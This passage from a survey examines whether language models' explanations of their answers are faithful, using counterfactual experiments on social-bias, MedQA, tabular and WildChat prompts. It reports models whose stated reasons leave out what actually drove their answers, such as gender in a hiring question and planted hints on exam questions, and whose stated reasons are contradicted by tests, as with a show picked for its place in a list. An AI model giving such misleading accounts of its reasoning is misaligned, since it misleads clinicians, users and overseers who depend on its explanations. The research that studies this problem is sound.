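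For the worst-scoring models on each of three datasets, Atanasova and colleagues found at least one such unmentioned word for 37% to 59% of the test questions. They tried many insertions per question, so these figures don't mean that half of all explanations were unfaithful. They acknowledge that an inserted word might work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text, in which case an explanation that left the word out could be accurate. They guessed this is rare but didn't test it.

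The paper also contains an early test of sufficiency, which builds a new question using only the reasons in the explanation. In one example, the model's explanation was that people talking doesn't mean they are having a chat. Given only the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the same model classified the first as implying the second.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found two faults in the inserted-word test. A model could pass it by repeating the whole question as its explanation, since that would mention every inserted word. The test also registered only changes in the model's top answer. A word that raised an answer's probability from 49% to 51% could count as influential, while one that raised it from 1% to 49% did not. Siegel and colleagues measured the whole shift instead:

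TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after the insertion, and the sum runs over the possible answers y. If there are two possible answers, the shift from 49% to 51% scores 0.02 and the shift from 1% to 49% scores 0.48. They then correlated the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. Explanations that simply repeat the question get no credit on this measure, because a high correlation requires explanations to mention influential words more often than other words.

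The two measures gave conflicting results for Meta's Llama 2 70B on a set of commonsense quiz questions. By the older test, the model's explanations scored best on this dataset, omitting only 24.1% of the inserted words that changed its answer. But the correlation was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 on questions like the one about the tall man. The quiz explanations repeated so much of the question that they mentioned most inserted words, whether or not those words affected the answer.

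Random adjectives are poor stand-ins for medical reasons, though. A patient's record can show frailty in a dozen places without using the word.

### Changing a whole concept

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed concepts instead of words. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Across 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and traits but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

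Their method automates this kind of comparison. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question, notes plausible alternative values for each one, and sorts them into categories such as "behaviour" and "identity". It then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and the rest as it was. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The effect of a concept C on the answer to a question x is

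CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D_KL( P(Y | x with C = c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

Here c′ is an alternative value of the concept, and P(Y | x) is how often the model gives each answer. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. In the nursing example, the swap changed the answer frequencies from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%, a divergence of about 0.42.

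The helper model also judges how often the explanations imply that each concept influenced the answer. In the nursing example, the rate for gender was 0%. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these rates. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects, and negative if they mostly cite those with the smallest.

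A question may contain only a few concepts, so a correlation calculated from that question alone would be unreliable. Matton and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which also uses data from the rest of the dataset. They assume that concepts in the same category have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. For example, if gender affects the answer to one hiring question, it probably affects the answers to others. A second hierarchical model treats each question's faithfulness score as a variation on a shared average, which is the score for the dataset. Sharing data across questions makes the estimates steadier, but the score for one patient's case then partly reflects other patients' cases. If a system's explanations were unusually unfaithful for one kind of patient, the method would tend to understate the problem.

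Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. The brackets show 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

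The intervals overlap too much for the table to establish that GPT-3.5 explained itself better than the newer models. Individual questions are more informative. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked who was "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. Without the information about wealth, the question was no less ambiguous, but both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made them more cautious, probably because of their safety training, and their explanations left this out.

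The same question shows a weakness in the score. For GPT-3.5, wealth had an effect of 0.28, close to the 0.37 for what the men were doing, but only 2% of the explanations cited it. The score was still 0.72 because the explanations always cited the most influential concept and almost never cited the least influential one. A good correlation can therefore hide an omission that would mislead a reader about a very similar case.

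One of the medical questions describes a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

For the medical questions, Matton and colleagues only removed concepts, because it is hard to say what effect a small change in a clinical value should have. This makes the results less relevant to the frail patient, who wanted to know what the system would advise if they were fit. Deleting frailty from the record shows what the system advises without that information, and it might well treat an 84-year-old as fairly frail by default.

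*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models, with 20 questions of each kind. In the basic set-up, the medical scores were between 0.17 and 0.29, and every interval included zero. On social bias, GPT-4.1-mini scored from 0.25 to 0.61 depending on the prompt and the examples it contained, although the intervals overlapped. Samples this small can reveal a particular hidden factor but can't be used to rank models reliably.

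### Keeping the reason and varying the rest

Matton and colleagues' method tests only the half of the claim that concerns changing the stated factor. Pawar and colleagues tested both halves on the same explanations. They counted eight models, but four of these were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning. In one task, the models matched a client, described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, the models rated the risk of a prompt that contained three or four suspicious passages. In both tasks, the models listed three factors as the most influential for each answer.

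To test necessity, the researchers changed a fact about the client to the most different value available, or deleted a suspicious passage. To test sufficiency, they kept one fact or passage and blanked out or deleted the others. They ran each altered version three times:

necessity = share of runs in which the output changed

sufficiency = share of runs in which the output stayed the same

The models' rankings of their three factors agreed only modestly with these scores. For the clients, the average correlation was about 0.35 on both tests. For the prompts, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. For 58% of clients, some factor the model hadn't named scored higher than the weakest one it had named. The same was true of only 26% of prompts for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. However, each prompt had at most one unnamed passage, while each client had fifteen unnamed facts, and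 with three runs per fact, one of them may score highly by luck.

The size of the change also mattered. When Pawar and colleagues replaced a suspicious passage with another of the same kind, for example by swapping one request for illegal advice for another, the risk rating changed in about 31% of runs. When they replaced the top-ranked passage with one of a different kind, the rating changed in about 71%. Much of a factor's apparent influence may therefore come from its wording.

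Their sufficiency test is also very demanding. Keeping a client's age and blanking out the other 17 facts is like giving the hospital's system a record that says only "frail". Surgeons don't need the explanation to hold for such a record, so an explanation can fail this test and still meet the local requirement.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* that the tester's choice of other cases can decide the result. Unless an explanation completely determines the model's output, it can be sufficient for one mix of inputs but not for another. Dasgupta and Frost's formal measure of sufficiency also depends on the mix of cases.

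Nguyen and colleagues have the model supply the cases. The model answers a question, explains its answer, then writes other inputs that fit the explanation and answers those too. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one. If a model says it didn't recommend surgery because the patient is frail, but then recommends surgery for many of the other frail patients it describes, its explanation was insufficient. Nguyen and colleagues call the property they test self-consistent sufficiency, and regard the test as a favourable setting for the model. Even so, the explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better.

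This procedure doesn't keep the new inputs close to the original, so a poor score could mean that the explanation was wrong about similar patients, or only that it didn't state its scope. A local version of the test would use frail patients of about the same age who are considering the same operation. It would also need some real patients, since model-written ones may not resemble those the hospital treats.

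### Medical exam questions in 2026

Several 2026 studies applied the method to MedQA questions. One of them, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions. After each model wrote out its reasoning, the researchers blanked out the material for one reasoning step at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

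The other 90% may still have been relevant. Blanking out one step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Similarly, if a tester deletes the word "frail" but leaves the weight loss, the falls and the walking frame, the system can still infer that the patient is frail.

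Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models, most of them fairly small, on 150 questions. Each model answered and cited five clinical concepts. The researchers then deleted the cited concepts from the question one by one and asked again. Deleting a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The rate was 19.2% for symptoms (30 of 156) and 31.8% for anatomical findings. The researchers advise clinicians to be cautious about explanations that rely mainly on symptoms.

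The design makes these figures hard to interpret. In the paper's worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, one of the cited concepts is DiGeorge syndrome. The model inferred this diagnosis, and the printed case never names it, so it is unclear what the researchers deleted.

Deletions also changed wrong answers more often than correct ones (39.8% versus 21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then give plausible medical justifications. A simpler explanation is that models are wrong more often when they have low confidence, and a low-confidence answer may change after almost any edit. Deletions had more effect on questions where the model's answer already varied from run to run, which supports this simpler explanation.

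The same three researchers provide a useful comparison. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the same six models and apparently the same 150 questions, but added a sentence about the patient's race and sex. This was not a clean change of one factor, because the sentence also gave an age, 45 by default, even in front of a case about a newborn. The table compares the effects of the different edits, with the first two figures averaged from the results for each model:

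| What the researchers did | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Asked the same question again | about 12% |
| Paraphrased the question | about 22% |
| Added a sentence on race, sex and age | 20.3% |
| Deleted a concept that the model had cited | 23.3% |

Deleting a stated reason changed the answer about as often as harmless rewording did. Some of the 19.2% of symptoms that seemed to drive the answer may have seemed to only because deleting them changed the text. Some of the other 80.8% may have mattered, but other clues supported the same answer. The 19.2% figure is weak evidence of how many cited symptoms the models relied on, and it could be too high or too low.

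The averages hide large differences between models. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting a cited concept changed 33% of answers and paraphrasing changed 14%, so its stated reasons did seem to affect its answers. For OpenBioLLM, deletion changed 28% and paraphrasing changed 51%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that faithfulness tests rarely measure this sensitivity separately. A hospital could run the system on paraphrases of the frail patient's record to get a baseline for judging the effect of changing the frailty.

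Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also asked the models to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a specified different answer correct. One successful edit doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. In a failed attempt, a model changed the sex of a man with a bowel disease, which did not affect the answer. Automated judges accepted only 228 of the 900 attempts, and no clinician checked their judgments. This low rate raises concern about methods that rely on a language model to edit cases, such as the one used by Matton and colleagues, although their editing model was stronger and had an easier task.

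### Frailty rarely changes alone

Matton and colleagues assume that an editor can change each concept without affecting the others, and they admit that their method sometimes fails when concepts occur together. Frailty, for example, goes with old age and illness, and it leads to falls, weight loss and the use of walking frames. If a tester writes "not frail" and leaves the rest of the record alone, the record contradicts itself, and the system may give more weight to the falls than to the edit. If the tester changes everything that goes with frailty, including age and illness, the new patient is no longer similar to the original.

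Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem with causal graphs, which map how factors influence one another. They built three collections of artificial texts: medical forum posts, job applicants' personal statements, and interviews with nurses about violence at work. In the graph for job applicants, for example, gender affects education and work experience, which affect how strong the applicant is. When the researchers change a factor, its causes stay the same and a program recalculates its effects. GPT-4o then writes a new text from the new values, with the same outline and invented author.

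For the 84-year-old, this approach would keep the age and the illness, which contribute to frailty, and remove the falls and the walking frame. That is roughly what the patient means by "What if I were fitter?" An auditor might instead want to know whether the system responds to frailty itself or to the signs of it. To find out, the auditor would have to change the frailty score and keep the walking frame.

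The two edits can give opposite results. Suppose the system responds only to the note about the walking frame. The patient's version removes the frame along with the frailty, so the advice changes and "frailty" appears to be the reason. The auditor's version keeps the frame, so the advice stays the same. Beckers's loan applicant faced a similar choice between letting savings rise with income and holding them fixed.

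Toker and colleagues used their texts to compare ways of estimating a factor's influence. In one method, a language model edited the text after being told which linked factors to hold fixed and which to let change. Its average error was 0.55, where 0 is perfect, and it put the effects of two changes in the right order only 49% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The best method instead searched a set of existing texts for one that had the new value of the factor and was otherwise as similar as possible. Its average error was 0.34, and it got the order right 74% of the time.

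On an older benchmark of restaurant reviews, language models' edits had outperformed this kind of matching. People had written its altered reviews by hand. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how a person would edit a text, which differs from working out what would follow from a real change.

Their method works because they wrote the graphs themselves, and they don't claim that the graphs describe the real world. A hospital would have to draw its own graph for frailty, and doctors might disagree about it because illness and frailty can each cause the other. If the graph treats the illness as a result of frailty, making the patient fitter in the test may also remove the illness that called for the operation. The hospital would be sensible to settle the graph before the test, for the same reason that it would settle the measure of similarity beforehand.

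### Must an explanation list every influence?

Many of these experiments penalize an explanation for omitting a factor that affected the answer. A widely read forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, objects that this standard is too strict, because decisions can depend on a huge number of factors, and people leave most of them out when they explain themselves, as everyone expects. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before answering.) *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that an explanation that omits an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

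The objection holds for some of the results. Pawar and colleagues allowed the models to name only three factors. If eight facts about a client mattered about equally, any list of three would leave out some that were just as important. Something like this seems to have happened, since the three named facts had an average necessity of 0.584, compared with 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones.

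Longer explanations aren't an obvious remedy. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) ran the inserted-word test on 62 models in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. Larger models' explanations were more faithful, but explanation length accounted for many of the other differences. Longer explanations mentioned more of the words that had changed the answer, but also more of those that hadn't. A reader given a long list of reasons learns little about which ones would have to change to get a different answer.

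However, local counterfactual faithfulness doesn't require an explanation to list every influence on the decision. The explanation can omit an influence that is the same in all the similar cases being compared, or one that varies among them without changing the decision. For example, the advice about the 84-year-old may depend on the patient being an adult, but an explanation doesn't need to say so if the comparison is only with other elderly patients. Neither exception covers gender in the nursing question, because swapping only the gender changed which candidate GPT-3.5 usually chose. The explanation could have mentioned gender in a few words.

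Afolabi and colleagues gave models exam questions, each with a one-sentence hint that named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A decision may have many influences, but that doesn't excuse leaving out a single sentence that usually determined the answer.

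The objection also doesn't cover cited reasons that had little effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations of the cheerleader's case omitted her mental state, which mattered most, and always cited her vital signs, which mattered much less. Incompleteness could excuse only the omission. The vital signs might have mattered more than they seemed to if other details in the case conveyed the same information. To find out, a tester would have to remove those details too.

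## Experiments in which the model names the change that would alter its answer

In the experiments described so far, a tester usually chose what to change about the case. Researchers can also let the model choose. For example, after the hospital's system advised against surgery for the 84-year-old, they could ask it to rewrite the patient's record so that it would have advised surgery. The rewritten record is a self-generated counterfactual explanation. It implies the claim "I would have advised surgery for this patient", which anyone can check by giving the system the new record.

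### Valid changes and minimal ones

Such an explanation is *valid* if the change it names switches the model's answer to the one the tester asked for. It is *minimal* if no smaller change would have done the same.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the 2026 experiment with 18 models, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A model predicts that he is at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for it to predict low risk, and the model replies that a pressure of 110 would be enough.

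Suppose the model's prediction switches at 125. The reply of 110 is then valid, and a reply of 80 would be too. But 80 would be valid for any cutoff between 80 and 135, so the clinician learns from it only that the model links lower pressure to lower risk, which any clinician would have guessed. A reply of 125 gives the cutoff. A reply of 130 names a smaller change but is invalid, and a clinician who believed it might prescribe just enough medicine to reach 130 and find the prediction unchanged.

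A model can give a valid counterfactual, one that changes its answer, by altering the input far enough in the right direction. A minimal counterfactual is the smallest such change, so asking for one tests whether the model can locate its own decision boundary, the point where its answer flips. The idea of looking for the smallest change goes back to David Lewis's analysis of counterfactuals in terms of the closest possible worlds.

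### Too far or not far enough

Minimality is hard to measure in ordinary text because nobody can try every possible smaller edit. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by using three small artificial datasets, each containing every combination of a few features. The model had to say whether a person earned more than $50,000, based on age and education (1,920 combinations); whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, based on floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600); and whether a patient had heart disease, based on age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936). The researchers collected each model's answer to every combination, so they knew exactly where its answer changed, whether or not the answers were true of real people or houses.

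They measured the size of a change with Gower's distance:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The formula averages how far each of the p features moved as a fraction of its full range. Blood pressure in the heart dataset runs from 110 to 180, a range of 70. Lowering it from 150 to 130 and changing nothing else gives a distance of (20/70)/4, or about 0.07. If that were the smallest change that altered the answer and the model lowered the pressure to 110 instead, the distance would be about 0.14. The difference of 0.07 is the excess distance, or overshoot.

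The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each received two separate requests. One asked only for a change that would alter its answer. The other asked for the smallest such change, explained Gower's distance, and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. The table averages the results over the seven models, counting overshoot only for valid changes:

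| Dataset | Valid, any change | Valid, smallest change | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.02 |

When the models could choose any change, their changes nearly always altered their answers, but on two of the datasets the changes were larger than necessary by more than a third of the greatest possible distance. When the models were asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, most of their changes didn't alter it, and they found a smallest working change only 14.9% of the time on average. No model did well at both altering its answer and keeping the change small.

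The low overshoot in the last column is weak evidence that a model can locate its own decision boundary. A tiny change works only if the case was already close to the boundary, so the overshoot is bound to be small. A program that always changed one feature by one step would show the same pattern without using any information about the boundary. High validity is just as easy to get with extreme changes, which in the housing task require knowledge of houses but hardly any knowledge of the model. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

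The failures on the second request are more serious for local counterfactual faithfulness, because each is a false statement about a case very similar to the original, where even the weaker reading requires an explanation to be right. However, the models had to name a change and had no option to say that they didn't know. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not describe current ones.

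### Why the models missed

Mayne and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, and its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the changes that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 wordings, so a boundary that shifts with the wording probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

Another possible explanation is that the models couldn't work out distances. In a separate test, they had to pick the closest of four houses to a given one. The models without extended reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time, so difficulty with distances may have held them back. The two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and 100%, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, but all three still failed at the main task.

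The researchers then read 30 samples of the reasoning that the larger DeepSeek model wrote out before answering about houses. The model compared distances competently, but it reasoned about what makes houses expensive and never considered what its own answer about the altered house would be. When the researchers gave it a six-step procedure that required it to predict its own answer to at least five candidate changes, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and overshoot also rose slightly. In one sample, the model considered a house with the maximum floor area and correctly identified a cut of 500 square feet as the smallest change available. It then predicted, with no evident basis, that this cut would bring the price below $1.5 million. The researchers noticed that such predictions were often wrong.

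They suggest that ordinary training gives a model no reason to learn how it would answer in a separate conversation. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### Whether larger models do better

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, had already tested validity on ordinary text, using seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, the usual measure of its size). Their six datasets included film reviews, decisions about people, and school mathematics problems. Validity ranged from 42% to 99% on the film reviews and from 0% to 13% on the mathematics problems.

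In one problem, the answer was the final weight of a box of sweets, 16 pounds. The researchers asked a Llama model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model raised the first quantity of jelly beans from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it solved the revised problem afresh, it answered 26. Changing that quantity could have worked, since 3.5 pounds would have given exactly 25.

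Validity also depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the model's context when it answered the revised question. For the larger Gemma model, validity on the mathematics problems was 6% in a new conversation and 85% in the old one. The old conversation contains the target answer, so the model may have repeated it. The lower figure is the relevant one for a hospital, where the next patient is a new case. For this reason, Mayne and colleagues checked validity only against answers from separate conversations.

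Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also had models name the parts of the text that had caused their answer and then alter only those parts. On decisions about people, this restriction cut the share of the largest Llama model's edits that reversed its decision from 90% to 47%.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reported that size matters a great deal. They tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the model had to say whether one sentence followed from the other. With the basic prompt, the Qwen 2.5 models reversed their own answers at these rates:

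| Parameters | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| 3 billion | 22% | 55% |
| 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| 14 billion | 81% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 95% |
| 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Across all models and prompts, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points. The edits also stayed fairly close to the original text.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues wrote that smaller models tended to produce valid changes more often than larger ones, which seems to conflict with both earlier studies. But their own results for the basic prompt don't support this. When the smaller and larger models of each family are compared on each dataset, the larger model produced valid changes more often in 12 of the 18 comparisons, less often in five and equally often in one.

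Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. But their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and the gains in the table mostly come below that size. The rates hardly change from 32 to 72 billion. The large models in both studies could nearly always name a change that altered their answer when the change didn't have to be as small as possible.

The two experiments still conflict on small changes. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, and their large models still succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas validity collapsed in the 2025 experiment. The most likely explanation is that a small edit to a text can change its meaning a lot. In an example from their prompts, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". In a long review, that edit would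 leave nearly every word unchanged but move the verdict from one extreme to the other. Replacing "dull" alone might have been enough, but Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that they measured closeness to the original and not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their result shows that larger models are better at identifying which words to change, but not whether they can judge how much change is needed, which the 2025 experiment measured.

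Some evidence from text agrees with the results on numerical datasets. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) limited two older models to changing a single word. This is the smallest possible edit by word count, so any edit that worked was minimal. Before training, the models' edits reversed their answers 5% to 30% of the time, depending on the model and the task. These rates may understate the models' ability to find edits that work, because some sentences may have had no single word that would reverse the answer. After training on one-word examples built from measurements of which word mattered most, the larger model's rate rose from 30% to 60% on judging the sentiment of tweets but fell from 24% to 19% on sentence pairs.

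Training may also ease the conflict between validity and minimality. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models of 4 to 12 billion parameters produce several edits of each text. They scored the edits on whether they changed the answer and how little they altered the text, then trained the models to prefer the best edits to the worst. Compared with prompting alone, validity rose by 12.55% on average, with no loss of similarity to the original. For Gemma 3 4B on one dataset, it rose from 62% to 68%. Similarity is not the same as minimality, so the trained models may still be making larger edits than necessary.

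A prompt can also make explanations more plausible but less faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues told models to identify the important words before editing, the edits usually became smaller and matched more of the passages that human readers had marked as evidence. But for the largest Qwen model, the share of film reviews on which the edit changed its answer fell from 94% to 83%.

### What one flip point leaves out

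Even perfect scores on validity and minimality would show little about which other patients an explanation holds for. Suppose two models predict low risk for the 60-year-old man once his blood pressure falls to 125. One uses that cutoff for everyone, while the other uses it only for patients under 65 and never predicts low risk for anyone 65 or older. If no other change is smaller, both models can truthfully give the same minimal counterfactual. A clinician who applied it to a 70-year-old would correctly predict the first model's answer but not the second's.

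A flip point also doesn't guarantee that going further in the same direction will preserve the new answer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who reads such an explanation as if the bank's model had a simple boundary. If the boundary is complicated, the explanation may lack stability (roughly, nearby cases get the same decision) and monotonicity (a further improvement doesn't undo the change).

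The smallest change may also be less useful to know about than a larger one. In the heart dataset, making a patient five years younger counts as a distance of 0.025, and lowering his blood pressure by 10 counts as 0.036. If either change would alter the prediction, the minimal answer is the change in age. A model that reported its exact blood-pressure cutoff would get a lower score for overshooting, even though its answer would be more useful.

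Deb Purkayastha and colleagues point out that naming a flip point is a different skill from giving the reason for a decision. The hospital's system could correctly report that frailty decided the 84-year-old's case and that a much fitter patient would get the operation, but misstate the exact frailty score at which its advice changes.

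## Explanations of behaviour found in ordinary use, and training on them

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a factor in advance. They inserted a word, planted a hint, swapped a gender or changed a column of a table, then checked whether the explanation correctly described that factor's influence. In ordinary use, someone notices that a model has done something odd and asks why, without a list of candidate causes. The cause could be anything in the prompt, or a tendency the model shows across many prompts. A model that reliably reports following planted hints might be no help in explaining such behaviour.

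In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds odd behaviour in large numbers of transcripts and looks for its causes.

### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

In the paper's main example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said it returns one from 2 to 9.

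CHIVE starts by giving the model each prompt 30 times, because one response might be a fluke. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% come from tasks that involve tools or special instructions. A typical evaluation run used 4,714 prompts.

Claude Opus 4.6 then reads all the responses to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a scale from 1 to 5. CHIVE investigates behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of responses. Opus also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, in this case whether the response puts the top of the range at about "max". The question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so nobody can redefine the behaviour to suit a result.

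Next, an Opus agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new responses to each edited version. Another model answers the fixed question for every response. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the number of responses with the error fell from 26 out of 30 to one.

Finally, a judge reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation. For evaluation data, CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps investigations that get at least 8 out of 10. The judge reviews the record separately, but it and the agent are both Opus 4.6, so they may share blind spots. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they base their evaluation on the measured effects of the edits and don't treat the explanations as ground truth.

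### How far the explanation about names reaches

The agent's explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma. The full record of the investigation shows how often the error occurred after each edit:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Both names changed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Both names changed, to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Both names changed, to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
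| Both names changed, to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Rest of the script removed | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Gemma asked to look for bugs | 43% |

Someone who knew only that the names had misled Gemma would correctly predict the effect of "a" and "b". They might also expect "max" to cause the error by itself, but the error was common only when both names suggested the ends of a range. They would probably expect an explanatory comment to prevent the error, but it mostly didn't. Removing the rest of the script tested whether the names were sufficient to cause the error, and the explanation passed that test.

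The last row shows why the written explanations should be read with caution. The agent considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful, and recorded this as refuted because the error persisted when Gemma was asked to find bugs, even though that request halved the error. The request may only have made Gemma check the arithmetic more carefully, but we can't tell from this experiment.

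These edits were all to one prompt. They test cases similar to this script in more detail than most of the earlier experiments did for their own prompts, but they don't show whether Gemma would misread a different function with the same names.

CHIVE also finds causes that a tester would be unlikely to plant. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and reasoned that the show "was a big hit". When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Anyone who believed the stated reason would have expected the model to keep picking the show after the list was reordered.

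### Tools that read a model's activations

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, each with a short label. All three had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an investigator tries to uncover it.

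The test consisted of claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed the rate by 15 or less. The request to look for bugs changed the rate by about 43 points, so it counted as neither. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought each of those edits worth trying. The researchers filtered out vague causes, results that didn't replicate and edits that changed several things at once, and balanced the numbers of true and false claims, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

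A predictor read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also use one of the tools up to five times. The scores below give the chance that a predictor rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
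| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The results were the same with a second model and with a model that reasons before answering. More tool calls made no difference. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings, but this didn't help either.

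According to Karvonen and colleagues, the main reason is that the tools rarely connect a cause to its effect. Their outputs usually mention both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but a reader of the transcript can already see both. The researchers found explicit causal statements in the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved the score by just 0.001.

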